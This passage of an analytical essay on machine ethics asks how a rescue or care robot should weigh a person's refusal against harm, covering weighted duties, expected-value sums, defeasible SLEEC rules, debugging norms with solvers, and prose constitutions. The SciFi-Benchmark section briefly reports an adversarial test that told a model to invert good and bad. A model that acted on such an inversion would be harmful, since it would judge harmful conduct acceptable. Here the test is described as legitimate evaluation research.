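The Andersons next put a learned principle into their medicine-reminder robot, a small humanoid called Nao. Their 2010 *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, describes how it works. A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these inputs to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties, and the levels change as time passes.

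The robot reminds the patient to take his medicine once reminding him becomes preferable to leaving him alone. If he refuses, it can accept his decision, remind him later or e-mail the overseer. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. If the medicine would only have eased mild symptoms, the robot should accept his decision.

None of the five inputs describes the patient's state of mind. The article assumes that he is a competent adult, and it omits the principle's condition that his refusal be less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx would accept the religious man's refusal of the antibiotic, but a robot that followed the article's version would report him to his doctor. That report is only an e-mail, which is a fairly small intrusion, but a rescue robot built this way would lack the most important information about the swimmer, their state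 of mind.

Anderson and Anderson (2017) describe a later care robot with seven duties, which include keeping its battery charged and watching for patients who stay still too long. Warning a patient scores −1 on autonomy, and notifying someone scores −2, a score the Andersons had once reserved for forced treatment. This change is harmless within one robot, because the scores only have to rank that robot's own options, but nobody can reuse them for a robot that seizes people.

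Reminder robots have moved beyond demonstrations. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a desktop companion that tracks a user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

### A sum for the swimmer

For the swimmer, the designers can replace the ethicist's scores with probabilities. Let L be the weight of a death, A the weight of overriding a competent refusal, and q the probability that her refusal is competent. (L meant something else in the earlier comparison of a lifeguard's errors.) Leaving her has an expected cost of 0.30L. Force has an expected cost of 0.02L + qA. The robot therefore uses force when

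$$(0.30-0.02)\,L>qA,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{A}{L}<\frac{0.28}{q}.$$

In the invented two-question test, q was 0.875 for a swimmer who passed and 0.25 for one who failed. After a pass, the robot respects the refusal only if A is more than 0.32 times L, which means that overriding about three competent refusals must be at least as bad as one death. After a fail, A must be more than 1.12 times L, so overriding a single competent refusal would have to be worse than a death.

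| A as a share of L | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Force | Force |
| Between 0.32 and 1.12 | Respect | Force |
| Above 1.12 | Respect | Respect |

The designers don't need an exact value for A. Any value between a third of L and slightly more than L gives the same policy, which respects the refusals of swimmers who pass and overrides the rest.

The sum also accounts for poor evidence. When wind hid a third of the answers, a swimmer who failed still had a 54% chance of being competent, which lowers the dividing line after a fail from 1.12 to 0.52. If A is 0.8 of L, the robot uses force on a swimmer who fails in a clear conversation but not on one who fails in the wind. Unlike a robot with the fixed 10% threshold, this one switches to force only at the point where the two options are equally bad by the designers' own values.

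### What the sum leaves out

The formula ignores injuries from force and treats overriding an incompetent refusal as costless. Let B be the weight of overriding an incompetent refusal and H the expected cost of injuries. The robot should then use force only when

$$0.28L>qA+(1-q)B+H.$$

A confused swimmer can be terrified when a machine grips her, so B isn't zero. If it is a fifth of A, the dividing line after a fail drops from 1.12 to 0.70. The risk of injury usually moves the line less. If force has a 30% chance of causing a lasting injury a tenth as bad as death, the line after a pass drops only from 0.32 to about 0.29, leaving B aside. The formula also uses the same 30% risk of drowning for every swimmer, although confused swimmers are probably more likely to drown. It leaves out the option of standing by, which changes the result a good deal.

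The treatment of death itself is more important. The formula gives the death of a competent swimmer its full weight, even though she knew the risk and accepted it. A soft paternalist would say that a rescuer who respects a competent refusal has made no mistake, however the swim ends. On that view, only the deaths of incompetent swimmers count against leaving, and the robot should use force when

$$(1-q)\times0.28\,L>qA.$$

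After a pass, the dividing line falls from 0.32 to 0.04, so the robot holds back if overriding a competent refusal is more than a twenty-fifth as bad as a death. After a fail, the line falls from 1.12 to 0.84. The original formula assumes the hard paternalist's view that the swimmer's acceptance of the risk doesn't reduce the case for saving her, although it looks neutral. Someone who thinks that a death she knowingly risked is still bad, but less so, could give it an intermediate weight.

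### Who decides how bad an override is?

No instrument measures A, so somebody has to choose its value. The designers may choose it without noticing. The search-planning objective J had no term for a refusal, which amounts to setting A to zero. An article on medical devices in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) warns engineers against "accidental paternalism in design" and recommends that users explicitly choose any setting that involves a moral decision.

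Suppose, then, that the swimmer sets A. She knows the risks and still refuses, so by her own values being dragged out is worse than an extra 28 percentage points of risk. That makes A more than 0.28 of L. If the robot is certain that she is competent, 0.28 is also the threshold above which it should respect her refusal, so the calculation gives the same answer she did. If the designers instead set A below 0.28 of L, the calculation overrides her. Weighing is useful when the robot doubts her competence, but when it has no doubt, the result depends on whose values it uses.

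A reasonable objection to letting her set A is that it is supposed to measure the wrong done to her, which may differ from how much she minds. A swimmer who barely minds being seized may have suffered the same wrong as one who is furious. On this view, A should be the same for everyone, and a public body should probably set it.

One way to estimate A relative to L is to use medical cases where people agree on what doctors may do. Suppose the antibiotic would cut the religious patient's risk of death from 90% to 5%. If doctors still may not force it on him, A must be at least 0.85 of L. Using 0.85 for rescues at sea gives the middle policy in the table, which seems about right. But this assumes that interrupting a swim is as bad as overriding a lifelong religious belief. If the wrong depends on what the refusal means to the person, 0.85 is too high for most swimmers.

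Some people will reject any figure, as Judge Campbell did in effect when he called human safety and autonomy incommensurable. Most of us can't say how many forced rescues are as bad as one death, and the question sounds strange. A defender of weighing can reply that every policy implies an answer. If a lifeguard service is sure that a swimmer is competent, and permits force when it lowers the risk of death by 50 percentage points but forbids it at 10, it has in effect placed A between 0.10 and 0.50 of L. Refusing to name a number therefore doesn't avoid the trade-off, but this doesn't show that the implied number is correct or that one number should apply to everybody. Someone who thinks that a competent refusal binds whatever the risk can also consistently reject weighing. No finite A is high enough to represent her view, so she should rank the duties instead.

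### A drunk patient asks for another drink

A case about alcohol shows how much can depend on the way a program discounts a person's wishes. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, discuss Mia, an alcoholic who cannot look after herself after an injury. She gets very drunk and tells her care robot to bring her more alcohol. Rautenbach and Keet work out what the robot should do under four ethical theories, any of which a user could choose in advance.

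Under egoism, which considers only Mia's interests, obeying her command supports her self-esteem, but the alcohol damages her body. Rautenbach and Keet suppose that the robot detects that she is 85% drunk, and that under her settings her commands carry no weight once she is more than 30% drunk. Bringing the drink then becomes optional, but the harm still counts, so the robot declines. Utilitarianism gives the same result because nobody else is involved. The Kantian version of the robot brings her the drink, on the grounds that declining would treat her as a means to the robot's own goal of healing her. A version that follows the Ten Commandments permits either choice.

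With the 30% cutoff, Mia's command has its full weight at 29% and none at 31%. The formula for the swimmer is better here because A loses weight gradually as q falls. The settings for the Kantian argument include a 50% limit on drunkenness, which Mia has passed, but Rautenbach and Keet don't apply it when they work out the answer. This is strange, because Kant asks people to respect *rational* autonomy, which drunkenness impairs. If they had applied the limit, the Kantian robot might well have agreed with the others.

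What Mia agreed to beforehand also matters. Erica Neely, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks a care robot should probably refuse a fourth glass of wine. A person who accepts a robot that looks after her health has consented in advance to some paternalism. If the robot's job is only to fetch things, Neely thinks it should bring the wine, and in palliative care the patient's pleasure may matter more than her health. Prior consent of this kind makes A smaller, but a swimmer who has never dealt with the lifeguard service hasn't given it.

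### From mild cases to lethal ones

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* answers the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who doubt the reasons for building machines that make moral decisions. One of their objections is that a machine can learn the correct moral answers only if its builders know enough about morality to recognise them. The Andersons reply that many ethical dilemmas aren't about life and death, and that it is unfair to reject the whole field because people can't agree on a few extreme cases. They would not let a machine act without a human operator where there is no consensus. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

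The consensus behind MedEthEx was fairly narrow. Its right answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the researchers took to reflect general opinion. The consensus did cover the case of a man who will probably die because he refuses an antibiotic, but none of the training cases involved the use of force.

Suppose designers added force to the program, scored it −2 on autonomy as the original scale suggests, and tested it on the swimmer confused by cold. Leaving her scores −2 on non-maleficence and +1 on autonomy, because her refusal isn't fully autonomous. Force scores +2 on non-maleficence and −2 on autonomy. Leaving therefore has a 3-point advantage on autonomy, which meets the condition *a* ≥ 3, so the robot lets her drown. If the ethicist had scored leaving her as 0 on autonomy, the advantage would be only 2.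 Force would then meet the condition *n* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2, and the robot would pull her out.

Anderson and colleagues never proposed to use the principle this way, and they expected to revise it whenever a new case showed that it was wrong. They could easily correct this mistake, because nearly everyone agrees that the robot should rescue the confused swimmer. But a program that learns from agreed answers can't learn what to do about the informed swimmer until ethicists agree about her, however many other examples it is given. By the Andersons' own rule, a robot shouldn't decide her case without a human operator, but it still has to do something while it waits for the operator.

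### Rescue agents and language models in 2026

*Moral Rebel Agents* contains a recent test of weighing in simulated search and rescue. Its researchers compared five programs, each of which had an order to rescue one particular victim:

- an amoral agent that simply followed the order;
- a utilitarian agent that also picked up other victims when this raised a total score;
- a deontic agent that followed the order but avoided hazard zones;
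- a utilitarian-deontic agent that picked up other victims and avoided hazard zones;
- a dutiful agent that did the same, but only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

The score added 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It subtracted 100 points for each death, and also subtracted the time taken and the exposure to hazards.

*Moral Rebel Agents* reports results from 1,000 random maps of 20 by 20 squares, each with five victims and five hazard zones. A victim who had waited 45 time units could no longer be rescued, and the vehicle could carry two people. In one version of the test, entering a hazard square took five extra time units. The amoral agent then completed its assigned rescue in 72.6% of runs, the deontic agent in 81.3% and the dutiful agent in 81.2%. The utilitarian agent completed its assigned rescue least often, because it kept stopping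 for other people. The dutiful agent saved the most victims on average.

The researchers then removed the extra time it took to cross hazards, to check that this delay alone didn't explain the dutiful agent's good results. Without the delay, the amoral agent always completed its assigned rescue, the dutiful agent did so in 81.1% of runs, the utilitarian agent in 63.3%, and the utilitarian-deontic agent in 50.7%. The dutiful agent also saved more people per run than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.54 against 1.36). The design goals of these two agents differed only in that the dutiful agent protected its commitment to the assigned victim.

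This commitment resembles Ross's duty of fidelity, and keeping it here didn't lead to more deaths. But it did so well partly because the utilitarian agents looked only one pickup ahead. A program that planned the whole mission might have saved more people by adding up the points, which weakens the result as evidence against weighing duties case by case.

No victim in the simulation refused rescue. If one had, the utilitarian agent would have taken her aboard anyway, because a passenger adds 50 points and the score deducts nothing for overriding her. If the researchers added a penalty of 60 points for carrying someone against her will, the agent would leave her, even though a death subtracts 100. It compares its score after a pickup with its score now, while she is still alive, so it doesn't count the death that might follow if it leaves. Besides a sensible value for A, the program needs to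 compare taking her aboard with what could happen to her if it leaves.

Developers of language models also ask their models to weigh considerations, but they give the instructions in words. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic asks the model to weigh people's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with something legal that would endanger only themselves, and generally to lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also tells the model to give basic safety information or point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. This approach is much closer to Ross's than to the Andersons', because Anthropic names the considerations and a direction to lean, but leaves the balance in each case to the model's judgement.

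The Andersons' complaint about intuition applies here too, since a model could present almost any answer as the result of careful weighing. Still, a written preference for autonomy gives more guidance than Ross did, and developers can test whether the model follows it across many conversations. For the informed swimmer, it suggests warning her about the storm and then respecting her decision. It gives less guidance on using force, because a model in a conversation can only inform, persuade or decline. If designers used the same model to control a rescue robot, they would have to decide whether guidance about helping people take risks should also govern when the robot takes hold of them.

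## Can rules with exceptions do better?

A robot's designers could also write rules with exceptions, such as "stand by when a swimmer refuses rescue, unless she is confused". Philosophers call such a rule *defeasible*. It has a default, which is what the robot does in ordinary cases, and one or more defeaters, which are conditions that cancel the default. If the robot concludes that it should stand by and then learns that the swimmer is confused, it drops that conclusion. In contrast, no later discovery can undo a valid mathematical proof.

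The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of such rules in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). On his account, a default gives a reason to act whenever its condition holds. A stronger default defeats it if the stronger one's condition also holds and supports a conflicting action. For the swimmer, designers might write three defaults, from weakest to strongest:

- If a swimmer is in danger, pull her out.
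- If a competent swimmer refuses, do not pull her out.
- If she then loses consciousness and her refusal did not cover this, pull her out.

Unlike a lexical ranking, which places one whole duty above another, these priorities hold between particular rules. Preventing harm can therefore override a refusal in one situation but not in another. If two defaults conflict and neither has priority, the theory doesn't determine which to follow, and the designers have to add a priority or another exception.

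### What "unless" means

A rule with "unless" doesn't specify what happens when the exception applies. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) discusses the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This doesn't imply that she misses the meeting when she is in Rome, because she might attend remotely. Likewise, "do not use force unless the swimmer is confused" doesn't specify what the robot does to a confused swimmer. The designers have to add "in which case" and name an action.

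A rule can also be ambiguous when its exception has an exception of its own. Suppose the robot must stand by when a swimmer refuses rescue, unless she is confused, in which case it pulls her out, unless a lifeguard is beside her, in which case it helps the lifeguard pull her out. Now suppose the swimmer who refuses is lucid and a lifeguard is beside her. In Troquard and colleagues' translation into logic, the second exception counts only if the first one holds, so the robot stands by. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a language in which the last exception that holds takes effect, so the robot helps pull her out. To avoid this ambiguity, *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with an explicit chain of "if", "then" and "else".

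### A care robot and a patient who refuses medicine

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) give the most direct application of these rules to refusals in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. They imagine a care robot whose user refuses medication. Respecting the refusal conflicts with preventing harm, and they resolve the conflict differently for critical medicines, such as insulin, and non-critical ones, such as vitamin tablets.

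They work out the robot's behaviour with a *decision ladder*, a diagram that psychologists use to break a decision into steps. The left side climbs from an alert (it is time for the medicine) to a diagnosis of the situation (the user refuses, and the medicine is critical). At the top, someone predicts the consequences of each option and decides which goal matters more. The right side descends from that goal to the tasks that achieve it. An ordinary ladder has one descending side. Townsend and colleagues draw two, one for each goal, and then split each of them by asking what would defeat it. This gives four rules:

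| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency, such as an inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls for support immediately |
| Critical | Moderate or low urgency, such as an antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Non-critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Non-critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls for support and resets the count |

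They then write the rules in SLEEC, a language for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that a machine should follow. The last two rules become one:

```
when ConflictIdentified and not medicationIsCritical
then IncrementNumberOfRefusals
unless numberOfAttempts>=10 then CallSupportAndResetCounter
```

Capitalised names stand for events, and the others for *measures*, facts the robot can look up. The rule means that when the user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot adds one to its count of refusals. If the count has already reached ten, the robot instead calls for support and resets the count.

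In this design, people make the moral choices beforehand and the robot only carries them out. Stakeholders such as doctors, carers and patients make the choices at the top of the ladder. Townsend and colleagues ask them to choose as if they didn't know their own place in society and might turn out to be the patient. They also cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that morally relevant factors don't simply add up. Consent, for example, can change how much a danger counts instead of adding a fixed amount to one side. A rule with exceptions can express this more easily than a weighted sum.

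However, Townsend and colleagues filled in the ladder themselves as an illustration and left interviews with stakeholders for future work. They didn't test the rules on a robot or with patients, and they don't claim that their choices are morally right.

Translating the rules into SLEEC also changed them. The version above counts a refusal but doesn't forbid the robot from giving the tablet anyway. In the rule for critical medicines, the two-hour exception applies only when urgency is below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency gets the one-minute deadline meant for inhalers. The encoded exception also lets the robot act at any time within two hours, although the English version requires it to wait.

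More seriously, no rule mentions the patient's decision-making capacity. A competent adult who refuses insulin gets it anyway. Only a hard paternalist could defend that, and it would probably be a battery in England if the robot used force. The ten-refusal limit is a sensible way to notice that someone has stopped taking her vitamins, but it would be a bad model for overriding a swimmer, because a swimmer who has refused ten times has made her wishes clearer.

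### Six rules for the swimmer

Here is a rule set for the rescue robot in the same style. The robot checks each measure when the triggering event occurs.

```
R1  when Refusal then StandBy within 1 minute
    unless confused then PullOut within 1 minute
R2  when Refusal and misjudgesStorm then WarnSwimmer within 1 minute
R3  when Refusal and wantsToDie then CallOperator within 1 minute
R4  when Refusal and acceptsHuman then CallLifeguard within 1 minute
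R5  when Refusal and acceptsHuman then not PullOut within 15 minutes
R6  when StopsResponding then PullOut within 1 minute
    unless refusalCoversThis then StandBy
```

R5 gives a lifeguard time to reach a swimmer who objects only to the machine. For the six swimmers, the rules produce these results:

| Swimmer | Rules that apply | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and strong | R1 | Stands by |
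| Underestimates the storm | R1, R2 | Stands by and warns her |
| Confused by cold | R1, with its exception | Pulls her out |
| Wants to die | R1, R3 | Stands by and calls the operator |
| Refuses only the machine | R1, R4, R5 | Stands by, calls a lifeguard and uses no force for 15 minutes |
| Loses consciousness | R1, then R6 | Stands by, then pulls her out unless her refusal covered this |

These results are sensible, at least for a soft paternalist. But R5 and R6 conflict if the swimmer who refuses only the machine passes out after five minutes, before the lifeguard arrives. R6 requires the robot to pull her out within a minute, while R5 forbids it to do so for another ten minutes. R5 conflicts with R1 in the same way if she is already confused when she asks for a human. The designers could let any rule that requires rescuing a confused or unresponsive swimmer override R5.

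The rules also have a gap. Suppose a swimmer refuses rescue while she is clear-headed and becomes confused ten minutes later. She is still talking, so R6 doesn't apply, and she hasn't refused again, so the rules don't return the robot to R1. The robot keeps standing by while she loses the ability to decide. Adding a rule that applies when a person becomes confused would fix this.

### Finding the faults before anyone gets wet

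Testing the rules on the six swimmers would have revealed neither fault, because each fault appears only when a swimmer's situation changes. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program can search for such cases. The program first turns each exception into an ordinary condition, so R1 becomes two rules, one for refusals when the swimmer is confused and one for refusals when she is not. A solver then searches for a possible sequence of events in which obeying one rule would break another. For R5 and R6, it could report a case in which someone who would accept a human refuses at minute zero and is silent at minute five.

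Gaps are harder to find, because the solver needs to know what counts as a bad outcome. People have to write down a *concern*, such as "a confused swimmer stays in the water for more than five minutes". The solver then searches for a case in which the robot obeys every rule and the bad outcome still occurs. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that checks for five kinds of fault:

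| Fault | Meaning | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a violation | On every refusal, one rule orders the robot to stay close and another orders it to leave |
| Situational conflict | Rules clash in some circumstances | R5 and R6, if she passes out while waiting for a lifeguard |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes nothing | A separate rule to stand by for informed swimmers repeats R1 |
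| Restrictiveness | The rules rule out something desirable | No force without spoken consent, so nobody can rescue an unconscious swimmer |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something undesirable | The robot leaves a swimmer in the water after she becomes confused |

Calinescu and colleagues describe faults of this sort in rules for a prototype care robot. If the robot found someone on the floor, it had to call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person did not assent, in which case it was forbidden to call during that time. Another rule required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm went off a minute after the person refused help, the robot could not obey both rules. The exception also stopped the robot from calling help for unconscious people, since they cannot assent.

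The researchers' repair applies the ban only to responsive people, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect a reply. It also shortens the ban from four minutes to one. This removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but it protects a conscious person's refusal for only a quarter as long, even when there is no fire. Keeping the four-minute ban and making an exception for fires would respect her more. A solver would accept either repair, because both remove the contradiction.

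In a larger test, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults and Kolyakov and colleagues report 40, apparently for the same set, which is roughly one fault for every four to six rules. Some of the eight had no technical training, but even experts in ethics or law need this kind of help when they write many rules together.

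They also have to understand what the program tells them. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training struggle to interpret the output of an older checker. Kolyakov and colleagues' first version listed every measure at every moment, though only a few mattered. After the researchers removed the irrelevant ones, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer resolved faults faster. Four people are too few to show much, and the new version also autocompleted their typing, which may explain part of the improvement.

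A separate check compares the rules with the robot's design. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, engineers accidentally let the care robot finish fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The program produces a timeline in which the robot misses its four-minute deadline. A rescue robot that finished a battery check before responding to a silent swimmer would have the same fault.

### Robot constitutions in prose

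Designers of robots that run on language models can write the rules in ordinary prose instead of the special notation. Researchers call such a list of rules a *constitution*. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated constitutions from 824 works, mostly science fiction. They asked a language model to recall moments when a machine made a decision, to suggest better and worse alternatives, and to write rules that would prevent the bad ones. This produced 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules.

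The model then amended the rules automatically. It listed ethical problems with a rule, rewrote the rule to address them, and repeated this up to ten times. One rule, drawn from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, barred the robot from starting violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The model flagged the exception as a loophole and amended the rule to exclude self-defence that puts a human at any risk.

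To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues used 51 questions with 264 possible answers. Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and all three agreed on 189. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged whether each of these answers violated a given constitution. In a second, adversarial test, the researchers instructed the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. These are some of the rates at which it agreed with the three people:

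| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended once | 650 | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 17,232 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| The same rules, amended ten times | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. The model had no constitution in that case, so it had to judge whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule.

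Amendments helped on average but not reliably. Two rounds improved the generated constitutions by 3.7 percentage points, though some constitutions got worse. A single round made Asimov's laws better in the normal test and much worse in the adversarial one. Ten rounds made the 128 rules about 18 times longer and gained only one point in the normal test, about two answers out of 189, but helped more in the adversarial test. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, leaves a compromised model less room for interpretation.

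The top score of 95.8% also calls for some caution. It is only nine answers better than the score for Asimov's original laws, and with 182 constitutions tested, one was likely to do well partly by luck. More importantly for the swimmer, the test used only the 189 answers on which all three people agreed, so an answer about dragging an informed swimmer ashore would probably have been left out. The model also only judged written answers and didn't control a robot.

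Prose does have an advantage over SLEEC. A language model given the instruction "respect a competent refusal, but rescue anyone who can no longer decide" might apply it to the swimmer who becomes confused ten minutes later, a case that R1 to R6 miss. But a solver can't prove how the model will apply "can no longer decide". Designers could combine the two approaches by letting a language model talk to the swimmer while a short set of formal rules controls when the robot may grip her.

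### Do the exceptions ever end?

Alan Turing argued in 1950 that nobody can write rules that cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Townsend and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee that people have found every defeater. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. R1 to R6 use five yes-or-no measures, which can combine in 32 ways, but 20 measures would combine in more than a million, even ignoring the order of events. A solver can search many of these combinations, but Troquard and colleagues prove that reasoning about such rules is hard in the worst case. A solver also finds a gap only if someone has written down the outcome to avoid.

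The usual reply is that people can see and dispute each exception, which is a real advantage over a weighted sum. Few swimmers could say how raising the weight of an override from 0.8 to 0.9 of a death would affect them. But if designers delete "unless refusalCoversThis" from R6, a swimmers' club can see that the robot will now rescue people who clearly said they didn't want to be rescued even if they were drowning. The club can object to the change without agreeing on a theory of autonomy.

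However, even when the rules are visible, nobody is likely to read a constitution of 309,457 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. An exception can also look clear when the way it is measured is open to dispute. Almost everyone would accept "unless confused", but whether the robot accepts a refusal from a swimmer with slurred speech depends on how it decides that someone is confused. People can't dispute the rule properly unless the designers publish that method too.

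Calinescu and colleagues want formal criteria for when to stop adding exceptions. One reasonable test is whether the robot can recognise the cases that an exception is for. Suppose an exception would suit 10 swimmers in every 1,000. If the robot recognises 9 of them but also applies the exception by mistake to 5% of the others, it treats 9 people better and about 50 wrongly. Unless each mistake does much less harm than each correct use does good, the rules are better without that exception, even if everyone agrees with it in principle.

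## What should the robot do while the question is open, and who decides?

A rescue robot can reach a swimmer before anyone has decided how it should treat her. It may still be waiting for her to answer a question about the wind, or for an operator to pick up the call. Whatever method its designers chose for making the decision, the robot has to do something in the meantime, and it has options besides leaving her or dragging her out.

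### From a warning to a forced rescue

| Action | What the swimmer loses | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Warn her | A few seconds of quiet | Corrects a mistake about the storm |
| Ask her questions | Some breath and attention | Tests her competence and the scope of her refusal |
| Offer a float | Nothing, if she may ignore it | Keeps her up if she takes it |
| Stand by | Her solitude | Allows a rescue if she goes under |
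| Call a human | Some privacy | May bring a rescuer she accepts |
| Guide her towards shore | Nothing if the robot only shows the way, but her freedom of movement if it blocks her | Shortens the swim |
| Hold her | Control over her body | Keeps her head up, but not warm |
| Haul her out | Control over her body, and the swim | Ends the danger from the sea |

A common principle in care is to take the *least restrictive effective action*. Under this principle, the robot considers only the actions that keep the swimmer's risk of death at or below the highest acceptable level, and picks the one that interferes with her least.

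The result depends on r*. If nothing above 2% is acceptable, only force meets the limit, and under the principle the robot should drag everyone out of the storm. If 10% is acceptable, it should stand by. English law comes close to the strict reading for people who lack capacity, because a gentler option counts only if it achieves the purpose as effectively. For a competent swimmer, the principle can't determine whether force is permissible. It only helps the robot choose among the actions that her refusal leaves open.

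The table lists actions roughly from mild to severe, but the robot doesn't have to try them in order. It should haul out an unconscious swimmer at once, for example. People also differ in how they would rank the actions. Someone who has told her employer that she is ill in bed may mind a call to the shore more than a brief grip on the arm, because the call could expose her lie.

Holding the swimmer where she is deserves more attention than it usually gets. A strong enough robot might keep her head above the waves for ten minutes while an operator talks to her, which a lifeguard could hardly do. For the swimmer who wants to die, this would be closer to the temporary restraint Feinberg defended than taking her to the beach would be. But it still uses force, and she keeps getting colder while she is in the water.

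### What standing by does to the sum

The weighing formula compared force with leaving. Compared with standing by, force lowers the risk of death by only 6 percentage points. With L again as the weight of a death, A as the weight of overriding a competent refusal and q as the probability that it is competent, the robot should use force only when

$$(0.08-0.02)\,L>qA,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{A}{L}<\frac{0.06}{q}.$$

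| Result of the two-question test | q | Refusal stands against leaving if A exceeds | Refusal stands against standby if A exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.875 | 0.32 L | 0.07 L |
| Fail | 0.25 | 1.12 L | 0.24 L |

After a pass, the robot should respect the refusal if overriding about fifteen competent people is at least as bad as one death. That condition is much easier to accept than the earlier one, where the figure was about three.

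More surprisingly, if A is 0.8 of L, the robot should now stand by when a swimmer fails in a clear conversation. Under the earlier sum it should have used force, but now force is worth using only when q is below 7.5%. Even a second fail might not lower q that far, so the robot might also need to see her swimming out to sea before using force.

The 8% is probably too low for someone who is confused. If her risk with the robot beside her were 20%, force would be justified whenever q was below 22.5%. A single fail puts q at 25%, so it still would not quite justify force. A robot that followed this calculation would use less force than the Mental Capacity Act allows, since the Act permits a rescuer to act once incapacity is more likely than not. The calculation also assumes that the robot could still force a rescue ten minutes from now, which may not be possible.

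### When standing by fails

Standby works only if the robot can save her once she is in trouble. Suppose it saves a fraction c of the people who would otherwise drown. Her risk of drowning is then roughly 30% × (1 − c), and the original 8% corresponds to a c of about 73%. If darkness and breaking waves cut c to 40%, her risk rises to 18%, and rescuing her by force would improve her chance of survival by 16 percentage points. After a pass, the refusal then stands only if A is more than 0.18 times L.

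The robot can raise c by moving closer, but the swimmer has asked to be alone. At the QuadBoat's top speed, the robot would take about 12 seconds to cover ten metres in calm water, which is a long time for someone who has just gone under. It might be better to offer her a small tow float with a radio beacon. If she agrees to clip it on, the robot can keep its distance and still find her.

The robot's battery limits how long it can wait. If the robot has 80% of its charge, uses 1% a minute to hold its position and needs 30% to bring someone in, it can wait for 50 minutes. After that it must leave or use force, and force again gains up to 28 points. It would be strange for her right to refuse to end because the battery is low. The lifeguard service knows at the start how long the robot can wait, so it should send a replacement well before then. If the service has only one robot, it should tell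 her when the robot will have to leave.

Another swimmer may need the robot. If a man nearby calls for help, the robot can leave her a float and go to him, and it can ask the operator to send a boat. Seizing her first would protect her while the robot was away, but would take minutes he may not have.

### Can a robot persuade too well?

A robot can take a decision away from someone with its warnings as well as with its grip. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines a person's autonomy while rational persuasion preserves it, a view that *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses in relation to language models. They say one sign of manipulation is that people feel played when they find out.

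On this view, the robot may tell the swimmer that the wind will strengthen, but it may not falsely tell her that the police have closed the beach, even if the lie would get her out sooner. It can also mislead her by leaving things out. If it says that she has a 30% chance of dying if left alone, and doesn't mention that it plans to stay, she will think she is choosing between 30% and 2%, when the robot's presence makes the real choice 8% or 2%. Hearing this might encourage her to stay in, but she can't make an informed decision without it.

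People sometimes give way to robots. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a robot suggested that participants move resources from one option to another, and they complied in 22 of 36 attempts (61%). They complied in nine of twelve attempts when the robot wore clothes and had knowledge about itself, and in six of twelve when it had neither, but this difference is too small to show that either mattered. Moving resources is also a much smaller concession than ending a swim, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often swimmers at sea would comply with a rescue robot.

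*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) suggests that a robot may be hard to resist because people see it as both a social companion and a calculating computer. This combination can give it an authority that compromises informed consent. A tired swimmer who hears "your risk is 30%" may mistake the figure for a measurement. The robot should say that the figure is an estimate and roughly how far off it could be.

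A kinder-sounding design would have the robot predict that she will be grateful tomorrow and choose whatever words are most likely to make her climb aboard. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns that steering people towards their predicted long-term interests can undermine the autonomy it is meant to serve, especially when the predictions rest on sparse data, and this robot has only two minutes of shouting over the wind to go on. The experts consulted for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) seem to have had a similar concern. They moved manipulation from the "empowerment" heading to "autonomy" because it directly affects decisions.

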